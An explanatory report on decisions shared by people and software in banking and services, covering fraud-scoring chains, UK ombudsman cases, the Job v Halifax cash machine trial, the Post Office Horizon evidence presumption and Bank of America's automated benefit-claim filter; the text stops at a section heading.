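# Decisions shared by people and machines in cash machines, telephone services and online shopping

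## How everyday services divide a decision between people and machines

A hybrid decision is one that software and people make together, each supplying part of the information or judgement. Banks, telephone companies and online shops make such decisions all day when they determine whether to approve a card payment, put a call through or sell a phone on credit. Most take less than a second and go unnoticed. Customers affected by a bad decision usually want to know who made it, but often no single person did.

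Machines can also be present without sharing in a decision. *Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2015), a survey of systems that join people and computers, covers only systems in which the machines change what passes between people rather than just transmit it. By that test, it includes online markets and excludes telephone networks. The test still works, but telephone networks now meet it because they block some calls and label others.

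Many hybrid decisions are also automated decisions, meaning that they take effect without a person considering the individual case. When a bank's computer declines a payment, for example, nobody at the bank looks at that payment, but people chose the rule that the computer applied.

### Six stages in one online order

Suppose a customer orders headphones for £80 from an online shop and pays by card. The decision to approve the order has six stages, which are divided between people and machines.

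| Stage | What happens to the headphone order | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule or threshold | Long before the order, people fix which payments to stop and how suspicious a payment must look | Fraud managers at the bank; the shop, through settings that its payment company offers |
| Collecting data | The amount, the delivery address and the customer's past spending come together in one record | The customer, the shop's website, the payment company, the bank's databases |
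| Scoring | A model gives the payment a number, the score, such as the estimated chance that it is fraudulent | Software, sometimes from an outside supplier |
| Acting | The payment goes through, fails or waits | The bank's software or the shop's |
| Reviewing | Someone examines a waiting payment and may contact the customer | A fraud specialist |
| Correcting | Someone lifts a mistaken block, answers a complaint, or changes the rule or the model | Customer service, complaints staff, an ombudsman, the model's developers |

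*ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes the middle of this chain most precisely. A model learns from past transactions and gives each new one a score between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given the facts on record. A list of rules then turns the score into an action. One rule might accept every payment that scores below 0.5, and another might decline any payment above a certain amount or raise an alert. People set the threshold, here 0.5, in advance. Rules can conflict over the same payment, so the system also needs an order of priority. Staff can switch any rule on or off at any time, so a payment for the same headphones, with the same score, may be accepted one day and declined the next.

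A retail bank's rules address both the risk of fraud and the effect on the bank's business of approving or refusing a payment, according to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020). The shop may also screen orders itself. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), which largely repeats suppliers' own descriptions, lists a product from the payment company Authorize.Net with 13 filters that a small merchant can configure, including checks on how quickly orders arrive and the internet addresses they come from. A shopkeeper who adjusts one of those filters controls part of the first stage of the decision without having written the software.

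A customer whose online order is refused can't tell which check stopped it. In November and December 2025 the British bank TSB declined several online payments by one customer. When he complained, the bank suggested that the shop's website might be the problem. In decision *DRN-6278125*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms in the UK, traced the refusals to the bank's own background checks.

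Different stages of a decision can also conflict within one bank. In 2025, a Chase customer asked whether the bank needed notice before she bought a vehicle on her new credit card, and staff told her it did not. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6232626* records that when she tried to pay a dealership £15,000, the system immediately declined the payment and then a second attempt. The staff who gave the assurance evidently did not control the acting stage.

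The Royal Bank of Scotland blocked a customer's debit card while she was abroad in August 2025. She asked by webchat for a call, but nobody rang until she was home. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5883420*, the ombudsman found the block reasonable but the failure to call her while she was away unreasonable, so all of the fault lay in the correcting stage. The ombudsman set compensation at £200 in total.

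*FAA Framework* (2025) describes how investigators' conclusions usually return to the detection system as new rules or as data for retraining the model. The paper also tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do the investigating, including on the borderline payments where a detection model is least confident. If a bank fully adopted that arrangement, a payment could be "reviewed" without a person looking at it.

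### Fixed rules, statistical models and AI agents

These chains use three kinds of program. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "decline any payment to this shop". A statistical model uses past cases to estimate how strongly each fact about a payment points to fraud, and applies those weights to new payments. An AI agent gets a goal and access to tools, and chooses its own steps. For example, a shopping agent can search for products, choose one and buy it on a customer's instructions.

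Whether each of them counts as AI matters legally in Europe because the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) stress. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes the definition in full. Its central requirement is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Agents do that, as do models that have learned from past payments, but a rule that a bank employee typed in does not. The law firm CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, reads the guidelines as excluding systems that only carry out rules written by people.

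The boundary of what counts as AI is still unclear. Another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, notes that systems reasoning from predefined rules and facts can count as AI, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), complained that the guidelines had magnified a contradiction already in the Act.

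A second dispute concerns logistic regression, an old statistical method that adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. The guidelines list it among the methods that can fall outside the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the exclusion covers only the use of such methods to improve mathematical optimisation, and that the Act still covers logistic regression used to make decisions about people. That seems the better reading, since the exclusion's wording is about optimisation. The guidelines are not binding, though, so the question remains open.

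A program can leave a customer with nobody to turn to even if it isn't called AI. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman describes a customer, Mr Z, whose bank blocked his purchases from one European online store as a matter of policy. The bank apologised for its poor explanation and offered him €200, which he turned down. The ombudsman concluded that the policy was a commercial decision it had no power to review, so Mr Z could not get anyone outside the bank to examine it, even though people had written it.

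*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the outputs of learned models are harder to predict than those of ordinary software, because developers don't give the models a complete set of instructions. With an agent, the steps it takes to reach an output are also hard to predict. Whether the system is ordinary software, a learned model or an agent, so many people contribute to the result that it is hard to single out one as responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

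### One declined payment and four kinds of responsibility

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5915811* describes the case of a man it calls Mr A, who tried to pay £229 for a theme-park trip with his Halifax credit card on 15 July 2025. He went through the bank's two-factor authentication, but the fraud system then flagged the payment as suspicious and Halifax blocked it. The bank did not contact him because it suspected that someone else might have his contact details. He missed a special offer and borrowed from a relative. Halifax lifted the block after he got in touch and confirmed the payment.

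His payment was a false positive, a legitimate case that the system flags as suspicious. False positives can occur even when the system works properly, because fraudulent and honest payments can look alike. A threshold low enough to catch most of the fraud will also flag some honest payments. After one customer had a long run of payments declined abroad, Santander looked into the pattern and took steps to block fewer. But the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5726415* found that Santander's fraud detection had been working as expected.

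Asking who was "responsible" for Mr A's declined payment combines several questions. Porter and colleagues separate them using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Any actor or event that helped cause the outcome, even in a minor way, has it, and having it does not imply blame. The suggested test is whether the actor or event was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to cause the outcome. Halifax's software easily meets this test, as do the people who set its rules. Mr A's own attempt to authenticate may also meet it, if something in the attempt triggered the flag.

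Moral responsibility also requires that the actor could have chosen otherwise and foreseen the consequences. On this account, software isn't morally responsible because it can't choose to act differently. Halifax's fraud managers are better candidates. They could not have foreseen Mr A's case, but they must have known that their settings would stop some honest customers, and they chose those settings anyway. Blame also requires a failure to show the care owed to others. The ombudsman found nothing unfair or unreasonable in what Halifax did, but that finding was about fair treatment, and someone could still think the bank's silence was careless.

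Halifax had no legal liability here, meaning no duty to pay for or repair the loss, because its terms allowed it to decline a payment when it suspected fraud. British law goes further in separating liability from cause. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a payment order that a bank refuses counts as one it never received for the purposes of the rules on late or failed payments. Those rules therefore treat the bank as having had nothing to carry out, even though it caused the payment to fail.

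Someone can also be liable without bearing the other kinds of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives the example of strict liability, which requires no moral fault. *What's my role?* (2024) adds that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong without having causally contributed to it. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the employee causes the harm and the employer pays for it.

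Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whoever or whatever caused it. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean being rightly open to blame.) Halifax was accountable for the declined payment even though it was not liable and was arguably not to blame. It had to answer the complaint and then explain itself again to the ombudsman. It also offered Mr A £50, though the ombudsman declined to order it to pay.

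A firm can meet this duty towards one audience but not another. TSB told the ombudsman in confidence why it had stopped its customer's payments but would not tell the customer. An investigator had earlier proposed £150 in compensation, believing the bank's system had been faulty, but the ombudsman awarded nothing after seeing the confidential evidence. The customer could not check that reasoning. Of the forms of redress (having a decision explained, reviewed, reversed or compensated), he received only a review.

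How much explanation a customer can demand depends on the country. The British regulations require a bank that refuses a payment to notify the customer and, "if possible", to give the reasons and a way to correct factual errors. Mr A complained mainly that nobody had told him. The ombudsman accepted the bank's explanation without discussing that duty, so the decision is a poor guide to how far a bank's suspicion that contact details are compromised excuses it from telling the customer. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official interpretation of the credit rules that refusing to authorise a transaction at the point of sale is generally not "adverse action", the category of decision that entitles a credit applicant to a formal notice.

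### What a person in the loop can do

As far as the ombudsman's account shows, no employee considered Mr A's payment before it failed. A common proposal for such cases is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, the software's proposal in an individual case. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that the phrase covers arrangements with very different effects, and they use a tool from the theory of computation to distinguish these arrangements.

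The paper models shared decisions with an oracle machine, a computation that can pause, send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. The type of arrangement depends on the number of "real queries", roughly those whose answers change which results remain possible. If there are none, the person can only let the process run or stop it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. If there is exactly one, at the very end, the person's answer is the result, and the arrangement is an endpoint action. If there are several, with no limit on their number set beforehand, the arrangement is an involved interaction.

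A route planner in a car can divide the decision with the driver in three ways. It can show one route, which the driver takes or ignores (trivial monitoring). It can offer several, marked as fastest or most fuel-efficient, and let the driver pick (endpoint action). Or the driver can begin with "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and carrying what. Each answer shapes the next question, and the planner may end up suggesting the train instead. The number of questions is not enough to identify this third form, because twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance amount to one choice from a list of about a million options. A long telephone menu can therefore give the caller little more influence than a single choice would.

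Card payments leave little time for people and software to interact. Visa's CyberSource advertises screening in under 600 milliseconds, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models*, and no employee can answer questions in that time. Services therefore tend to let software settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of hybrid systems by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), calls this "learn to abstain" and treats it as a separate paradigm between plain human oversight and full collaboration. This arrangement limits human review as a safeguard, because reviewers see only the cases that the software sends them.

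Even then, the reviewer may add nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a fraud specialist to confirm a mistaken flag, or to overlook a problem because no flag appeared. A specialist who approves every payment below the threshold and refuses every one above it formally has an endpoint action but has in practice returned to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues find the same shift in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's score itself as an automated decision because the banks that received it relied on it so heavily.

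Too many false positives can lead staff to disregard a machine's correct warnings. In April 2025, two men carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground after an AI scanner had flagged both for a second check, but staff never checked them with a metal-detecting wand. The paper suggests that the guards may have grown tired and stopped trusting the scanner after searching many harmless visitors. This explanation is conjecture, but if it is right, adding a human check may not make up for a badly set threshold.

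Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, since every question the machine puts to a person reveals something about what it is doing. But they claim that this involves an unavoidable trade-off. The more often person and machine exchange questions and answers, the more easily an outsider can follow the process, but the harder it is to establish which contribution produced a bad result. This is because each answer changes the next question, and each question changes how the person sees the case. A complete log would record the exchanges but not which of them mattered. In simpler arrangements, the person's part is clear but the machine's work is opaque. Chiodo and colleagues therefore argue that legal responsibility is harder to assign for a system that is easier to explain. This may create a responsibility gap, a harm for which it is claimed that no person can fairly answer.

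The argument is theoretical, as the paper acknowledges, and it is more convincing about causes than about liability. Even when blame is easy to assign, it can be assigned to the wrong person. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was only monitoring the car and had been looking away from the road, and the system first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact. Porter and colleagues note that she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

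The law does not always need to identify the decisive contribution. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in which nobody could show which of several employers had exposed the worker to the fatal fibre. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure. Some legal scholars criticised the rulings for putting policy in place of principle. But a court or legislature that took the same approach to a bank and its software supplier could assign the loss without establishing which person or machine had determined the decision.

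## The disputed cash machine withdrawals in Job v Halifax

In 2009 a county court judge in Nottingham had to decide who should bear a loss of £2,100. Halifax had debited the money from Alain Job's current account because its computers had recorded eight cash machine withdrawals with his card and PIN. Job said that he had not made them and that nobody else had used the card. Judge Inglis ruled for the bank without establishing exactly how the withdrawals had happened.

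Each withdrawal was an automated decision. Halifax's later refusal to refund Job was a hybrid decision, in which the bank's staff relied on the software's record of the withdrawals. Most of the argument in court was about how far that record could be trusted.

### From the card to the log entry

Job's card used the EMV standard, which is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa and is known in Britain as Chip and PIN. A cash withdrawal has six steps.

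1. A personalisation bureau, working for the bank, loads the card's chip with the customer's details and a secret key that should belong to that card alone. The customer then keeps the card.
2. The customer inserts the card and types the PIN. The machine, which may belong to a different bank, encrypts the PIN and sends it to the customer's own bank. The card does not check it.
3. The machine sends the chip the amount, the date and a number that should be unpredictable. The chip adds its running count of transactions and uses its key to compute a code from all of these. This code is the request cryptogram, which travels to the customer's bank over a shared network (LINK, in Britain).
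4. The bank works out what the code should be, using its own means of deriving the card's key, and compares the two. It also checks the PIN and the balance. Its reply contains a decision and a second code, the response cryptogram.
5. The chip checks the reply and produces a third code, the transaction certificate, which completes the withdrawal.
6. The bank's system writes the result to a log. The machine's owner and the network usually keep records too.

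The customer controls only the card and the PIN. Banks, their contractors and the network own everything else, including nearly all the evidence.

The request cryptogram is the most useful part of that evidence. In symbols:

C = MAC(K; amount, date, n, t)

Here K is the card's key, n is the machine's unpredictable number, t is the chip's transaction count, and MAC is a message authentication code, which nobody should be able to produce without the key. A correct C is good evidence that a chip holding K took part, but it doesn't show who typed the PIN. The same key makes and checks the code, so nobody can test C afterwards without K. A court that has neither C nor K must rely on a log entry recording that the bank's own system accepted the code.

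### Eight withdrawals and a 180-day limit

Job had come to Britain from Cameroon in 2000 and was waiting for a decision on his asylum claim. He could not legally work, and a cousin who played professional football helped to support him. On 21 February 2006 his account held £3,565.59. Over the next eight days someone took out £300 on every day but one, always from one of two machines near his home in Reading, one belonging to HSBC and the other to NatWest.

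Job said where he had been during each withdrawal, mostly at home or with a football team he coached. On the evening of 1 March he checked his balance at a supermarket cash machine and saw that money was missing. He did not ring the bank because he thought the office would be closed. The last withdrawal was at 22:50, when, by his account, he was at home watching television. Before going to bed he hid the card under a griddle drum in the garden. He went to the bank the next morning, but Halifax eventually refused to refund him. The ombudsman rejected his complaint, and he sued in March 2007. Stephen Mason, a barrister who had edited a book on electronic evidence, represented him without charge.

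Halifax had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which meant showing that its explanation was more likely than not. Job insisted that the card had never left him and that nobody else knew the PIN. Both sides accepted that he would lose if the bank could show that someone had used the genuine card and PIN, and could rule out a system error or a fraud unconnected with him.

By then, the most helpful records no longer existed. Halifax kept the detailed authentication data, including the request cryptograms, for 180 days, a period that ended in late August 2006, almost six months after Job first complained and nearly seven months before he sued. The original card was also gone, according to Finextra's *Court sides with Halifax in chip card clone case*.

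The card's key was also unavailable, though accounts of the reason differ. Before the trial, Job told Finextra that Halifax had refused to produce it (*Update on Halifax EMV lawsuit*). In court, Ian Brown, a cryptography consultant at the bank's parent group, said that no system stored the key and the bank had no way to generate it. Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson wrote in *Security Protocols and Evidence* (2014) that the bank was unwilling to disclose the key because it came from a batch key that also protected other cards still in use. Murdoch was Job's expert witness, so he knew the dispute well but was not neutral. On either account, no outsider could have checked a cryptogram even if the bank had kept it.

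Halifax did produce a printout of its transaction log. The part that Murdoch and Anderson reproduce in their slides is mostly unlabelled computer codes. A few entries are readable, including a balance enquiry at 13:31:16 on 22 February and a transaction 40 seconds later. Brown told the court that the codes showed a chip transaction and that a magnetic stripe transaction would have looked different.

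This mattered because criminals could easily copy a stripe, and in February 2006 a cash machine could still use the stripe if it failed to read the chip. Brown's written statement had implied that Halifax already blocked such withdrawals, but when testifying, he limited the claim to September 2006. The judge nevertheless accepted his interpretation of the printout. Job's side could do little to test that interpretation because the bank supplied no documentation for the codes and did not explain how a failed security check would appear in an entry.

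### How likely was a failure of the system?

Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, agreed that a physical attack on the chip was unlikely but described five other ways the bank's log could show withdrawals that Job had not made. An error in designing or preparing the card might let someone extract its key. The bureau might produce duplicate cards by mistake. The bank's system might wrongly record a successful chip check. A criminal might also compromise either the bureau or the bank's authorisation server.

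David Baker of APACS, the banks' payments trade association, answered for Halifax that he knew of no such breach. The industry had issued more than 300 million chip cards, and he would have expected a breach to affect many of them rather than Job's alone. This is a good argument against a stolen master key but a weaker one against a duplicate card, since one production error could affect a single customer. Murdoch had recently tested two cards that a bank had posted to the same person several days apart and found them identical. The court heard few details of that incident, and nothing connected it with Job.

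Murdoch accepted that failures were probably rare but said that their rarity was irrelevant. Job had disputed his withdrawals, and the bank's records showed them as chip transactions, so they were not a random sample of all withdrawals. The court therefore had to compare the possible explanations for a disputed withdrawal of that kind. If, in every ten million withdrawals, one resulted from a system failure and nine were genuine ones that customers later denied, failures would be extremely rare but would still account for one disputed withdrawal in ten. Halifax would win on those invented figures, but it would lose if nine were failures and one was a genuine withdrawal.

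Nobody gave the court real figures for either. The judge thought Murdoch was avoiding the comparison, a fair criticism since his argument required one. But the banks had far more of the relevant data than he did. Mason objected that Baker's assurance showed only that the banks were unaware of a breach.

### The bank's explanation and the judge's warning

Adam Kramer, Halifax's barrister, argued that by far the most likely explanation was that someone had used Job's card and PIN. A system failure or an exceptionally skilled attack, he said, would have come to light elsewhere. He thought a fraudster was unlikely to have chosen a basic account with no overdraft. Not knowing how little the account might hold, a fraudster was also unlikely to have settled for £300 a day in cash when the card could buy goods too. The withdrawals had taken place near Job's home and stopped just before he reported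 them. Kramer also pointed out that Job had lost about seven cards in a few years.

The printout suggests that whoever made the first withdrawal had checked the balance seconds earlier, which undermines the claim that a fraudster would not have known what was in the account. The use of two familiar machines is better evidence for the bank, since a stranger with a cloned card could have used any machine. It is weaker evidence against a thief who lived nearby.

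Kramer also told the court that the PIN could not be found on the card and was always sent encrypted. Mason corrected this in an editor's note to the published judgment, and regretted missing the error when the judge invited both barristers to comment before publication. Anderson, also a security researcher at Cambridge, had pointed out that the chip stores the PIN unencrypted and that shop terminals send it to the card unencrypted. Cash machines do traditionally encrypt the PIN before sending it to the bank, but according to the note, an attacker could still change a refusal into an approval because the bank's replies are generally not encrypted. The correction weakens Kramer's evidence about the PIN, but it doesn't explain Job's withdrawals, because Halifax's log should still have shown refusals if an attacker had altered the replies on their way to the machine.

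Judge Inglis did not accept that the bank had to demonstrate every step of the process. He inferred that the genuine card and PIN had been used, since there was no known history of successful attacks on such withdrawals and no evidence of a system failure. He said the surrounding circumstances were a significant help. He found only that Job had made the withdrawals, had authorised someone else to make them, or had been grossly negligent with the card and PIN.

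Those three possibilities omit a relative or visitor who watched Job type his PIN and borrowed the card, which could in principle have happened without gross negligence on Job's part. This was hard to explore because Job maintained that the card had always been with him. The court therefore assigned the loss without identifying who had caused it.

The judge ended by stressing that his decision had no wider significance and warning banks that a court without such helpful surrounding evidence might reach a different result. Such a court might hold a bank's failure to preserve the full original records against it. Halifax had failed to preserve them even after the dispute began. The judge also accepted Mason's caution against assuming that a computer is working properly, and said that a bank might sometimes need better statistics and evidence about operational problems to make its case. Finextra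 suggested at the time that other banks might want to consider the warning about deleted records.

Few customers could afford to find out whether another judge would act on it. The court ordered Job to pay £15,000 towards Halifax's costs, plus £830 for the trial, in a dispute over £2,100. Job had no assets that the bank could seize, but a customer with savings or a house would have risked much more.

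### Designing payment systems for disputes

Murdoch and Anderson argue that Job's difficulties came from the design of the payment system. Its security checks are designed for deciding whether to pay. A successful fraud has by definition passed those checks, so repeating them during a dispute reveals very little. Murdoch and Anderson therefore call for a further check used only when someone disputes a payment.

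A handwritten signature is easier to forge than a PIN is to guess, but the forgery stays on the paper for an expert to examine. A thief who types the correct PIN leaves the same record as the customer would. Banknotes have several layers of protection for a similar reason. The public knows some of the security features, bank tellers know more, and only the issuer knows them all.

*Security Protocols and Evidence* proposes five principles. A bank should retain all the data from a payment and be able to disclose it with the keys needed to check it. Designers should test the procedures that police, lawyers and experts will use in a dispute, just as they test the payment itself. The parts of the system that produce evidence should have a published design. A successful attack on the system should not destroy the evidence of the attack. Independent experts appointed by the regulator should review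 how banks investigate disputes.

Halifax's handling of Job's case most clearly failed the first principle. The fourth is harder to meet, because even a complete record can be wrong. Some payment terminals used a simple counter where the standard required an unpredictable number. A criminal who could predict the number could collect a valid code from a card and use it later in a different terminal, creating a record of a payment that the card never made at that terminal. The research on this weakness mostly came after the trial, and nothing shows that anyone used the method against Job, but it undermines the assumption that a valid code settles a dispute.

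Several of the proposed remedies need no new payment network. Every chip already counts its transactions, so if a genuine card and a clone are both in use, their counts are likely to overlap. An investigator could compare the card's counter with the bank's logs if the customer still had the card, but banks commonly told customers to cut it up. Murdoch and Anderson also suggest an audit log protected by a separate key, which the bank could disclose without endangering other cards, and a "forensics mode" in which a card could no longer make payments but would reveal its records.

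Even these measures would leave some disputes unresolved. At a cash machine the bank checks the PIN, so the card's own log could not confirm that the PIN was correct. No log could show whether a thief had learned it through the customer's carelessness. Banks also reasonably worry that weak evidence will force them to refund customers who are lying. The proposals would help with that too, since honest banks and honest customers both need reliable evidence.

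Incentives are the harder problem. Murdoch and Anderson argue that whoever designs and maintains a payment system must pay when it fails, or the design will stay poor. They cite the British Crime Survey for 2008/09, in which 44% of card fraud victims did not get all their money back. Customers therefore bore part of the cost of a system they could not change. Banks did not necessarily refuse all these victims wrongly, because some may have been negligent or may not have asked for a refund.

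### Card and PIN as proof of consent

European lawmakers had already considered how much weight a bank's record should carry. Under a 2005 draft of the Payment Services Directive, a recorded use of a card or similar instrument "shall not, of itself, be sufficient" to prove that the customer had authorised a payment. Under the version adopted in 2007, such a record would "not necessarily be sufficient". The word "necessarily" allows for cases in which the record alone is enough.

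Murdoch and Anderson discuss this change alongside a 2002 submission in which Barclays opposed any weakening of its records' value as evidence. The bank's contracts treated those records as conclusive evidence except for obvious errors. The submission came three years before the draft, so it can't have been a response to that wording, but it shows what at least one large bank wanted from the law.

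A 2025 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-5514147*, sets out the current British position. Halifax may hold a customer liable for disputed payments if the evidence suggests that he probably made or authorised them, but it cannot treat the use of the card and PIN as conclusive proof that he did. Unless the bank can show consent, it has no authority to debit the account.

The customer in the 2025 case, Mr H, disputed four withdrawals totalling £480 over seven days. He said that he still had his card and that nobody else knew the PIN. Halifax's data showed that the genuine card and correct PIN were used each time. Police looked at CCTV footage of the machine and reported that nobody was visible at the times of several withdrawals.

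The ombudsman still found for Halifax. Mr H had also made an undisputed withdrawal from the same machine, and the data for it matched the data for the disputed ones. No complaint to the service had yet involved a cloned chip. The ombudsman thought a problem with the CCTV was more likely than an error in the bank's data, although he had not seen the footage and could not check its timings. He also could not test Halifax's claim that British cash machines no longer accept the magnetic stripe for withdrawals.

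Matching data is reasonable evidence against a copied stripe. It is weaker evidence against a duplicate chip or a fault that passes the normal checks, because either could produce the same data. The transaction counter might have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the decision doesn't mention it. Preferring the bank's record to the footage also risks automation bias, though a wrong camera clock is a common enough explanation for a discrepancy between them.

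The two Halifax cases also show how easily a spending pattern can count against a customer. In Job's case, the bank argued that repeated withdrawals at the daily limit did not look like fraud, and it relied on the absence of other withdrawals during the period. In Mr H's case, withdrawals below the daily limit counted as evidence against fraud, as did genuine transactions between the disputed ones. Each argument may be sensible on its own facts, but a customer has little chance of challenging either without published figures on how card thieves behave.

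### The Post Office prosecutions and the presumption about computers

Job and Mr H stood to lose money, but many subpostmasters, who run local Post Office branches, lost their livelihoods or went to prison because of computer records. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office treated them as evidence of dishonesty. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

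English criminal law was once stricter about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on such evidence to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. The Post Office wanted the rule changed. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, which took effect in 2000.

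Courts have since applied a common law presumption, stated in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, explains that such presumptions are meant to save the time and expense of proving the obvious. In principle, an accused person needs only a little evidence to displace the presumption.

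In practice, a subpostmaster could be unable to get even a little evidence of a fault. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but it could use Horizon's figures to show money was missing without first showing that Horizon worked. A subpostmaster who said the figures were wrong had to point to a fault in a system that the Post Office and its supplier controlled. Jo Hamilton, who was wrongly convicted, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. Job had at least faced a bank that accepted the burden of proof, and he had his own expert.

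The presumption cannot explain everything that went wrong, because any convictions before the repeal came under the stricter rule. And a rule about evidence would not have been enough if an organisation concealed what it knew. The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes the volume as highlighting the human impact of the misuse of computer evidence. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was accurate.

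Progress in holding individuals accountable has been slow. A police investigation is still under way. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that in 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred a former Post Office general counsel to a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry. The tribunal has certified only that there is a case to answer. The article also reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters in court.

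The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption between January and April 2025. Bringing back section 69 would have a drawback because, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out, computer evidence now appears in cases ranging from complex fraud trials to mass prosecutions for driving offences. The ministry warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases down. Mason, still working on the problem sixteen years after Job's trial, responded with *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

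Probable Futures told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption are out of date, because the justice system now uses AI models whose outputs are probabilities. Establishing that such a model was "working" may not show that its output was correct. A facial recognition system can operate as designed and still identify the wrong person, just as a working fraud filter can stop a legitimate payment.

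An amendment proposed in the House of Lords would have overturned the legal presumption about the reliability of computers and let courts question those who submit computer evidence about its reliability, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*. A minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

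By March 2026 the government was looking for a solution in the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's complaint that this would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. He also asked for matching changes to the rules for civil courts, which would hear a dispute like Job's. In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed its call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, and the presumption apparently remained in force.

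## Bank of America's automated fraud filter

Halifax refused to refund Alain Job because its staff trusted a computer record of his withdrawals. For more than eight months in 2020 and 2021, Bank of America used software to refuse similar claims without further investigation. The claims came from unemployed Americans who said someone had taken benefits from their prepaid debit cards. Most of what is publicly known comes from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement the bank signed without admitting or denying the regulator's findings.

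The bank had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto these cards. Each state decided who qualified, while the bank issued the cards, loaded the money and dealt with disputes. Millions of people lost their jobs when the pandemic began, and national unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020.

### Three indicators in place of an investigation

Until late September 2020, the bank investigated when a cardholder reported a transaction as unauthorised. It might compare the location with the cardholder's home or usual spending, look at camera footage if it owned the cash machine, or ask the cardholder for more information. These checks could help either side, since footage might show either a stranger or the cardholder at the machine.

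Claims surged over the summer. The bank told its financial crime and information security teams to develop a response, and in late September it approved the filter they designed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). From 28 September, the bank ran every claim of an unauthorised transaction on these cards through the filter.

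If a claim met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, refused the refund and froze the account. It no longer took any of the earlier steps for those claims.

The first indicator covered PIN transactions where the cardholder said someone else had obtained the PIN. According to the court's summary of the evidence, every claim about a cash machine withdrawal met this indicator, so it could not separate the honest ones from the dishonest ones. The public version of the court's order redacts most of the bank's reasons for choosing the indicator.

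A correct PIN was also weaker evidence here than in Job's case. California's benefit cards had only an easily copied magnetic stripe until the bank began issuing them with chips in July 2021. The bank's ordinary debit cards had carried chips since 2014.

The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* calls the filter "a simple set of flags", which makes it closer to a fixed rule than to a statistical model. Each refusal was automated. The treatment of accounts after a refusal changed several times.

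| Period | What the bank did when a claim met an indicator |
|---|---|
| 28 September to 3 October 2020 | Refused the claim and froze the account |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | Refused the claim, but failed to freeze the account as it had intended |
| 3 December 2020 to 17 March 2021 | Refused the claim and froze the account; around 17 December, also froze most of the accounts it had missed |
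| 18 March to 8 June 2021 | Refused the claim and blocked the card |

A freeze stopped the cardholder from accessing the money in the account, and the bank rejected new benefit payments into it. A block also stopped all transactions, but the cardholder could lift it by proving their identity to the bank.

The CFPB describes only one malfunction of the filter, its failure to freeze accounts in the autumn of 2020, and that failure benefited cardholders. The harm came from the filter working as the bank had designed it to.

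### Refused claims and reversed refunds

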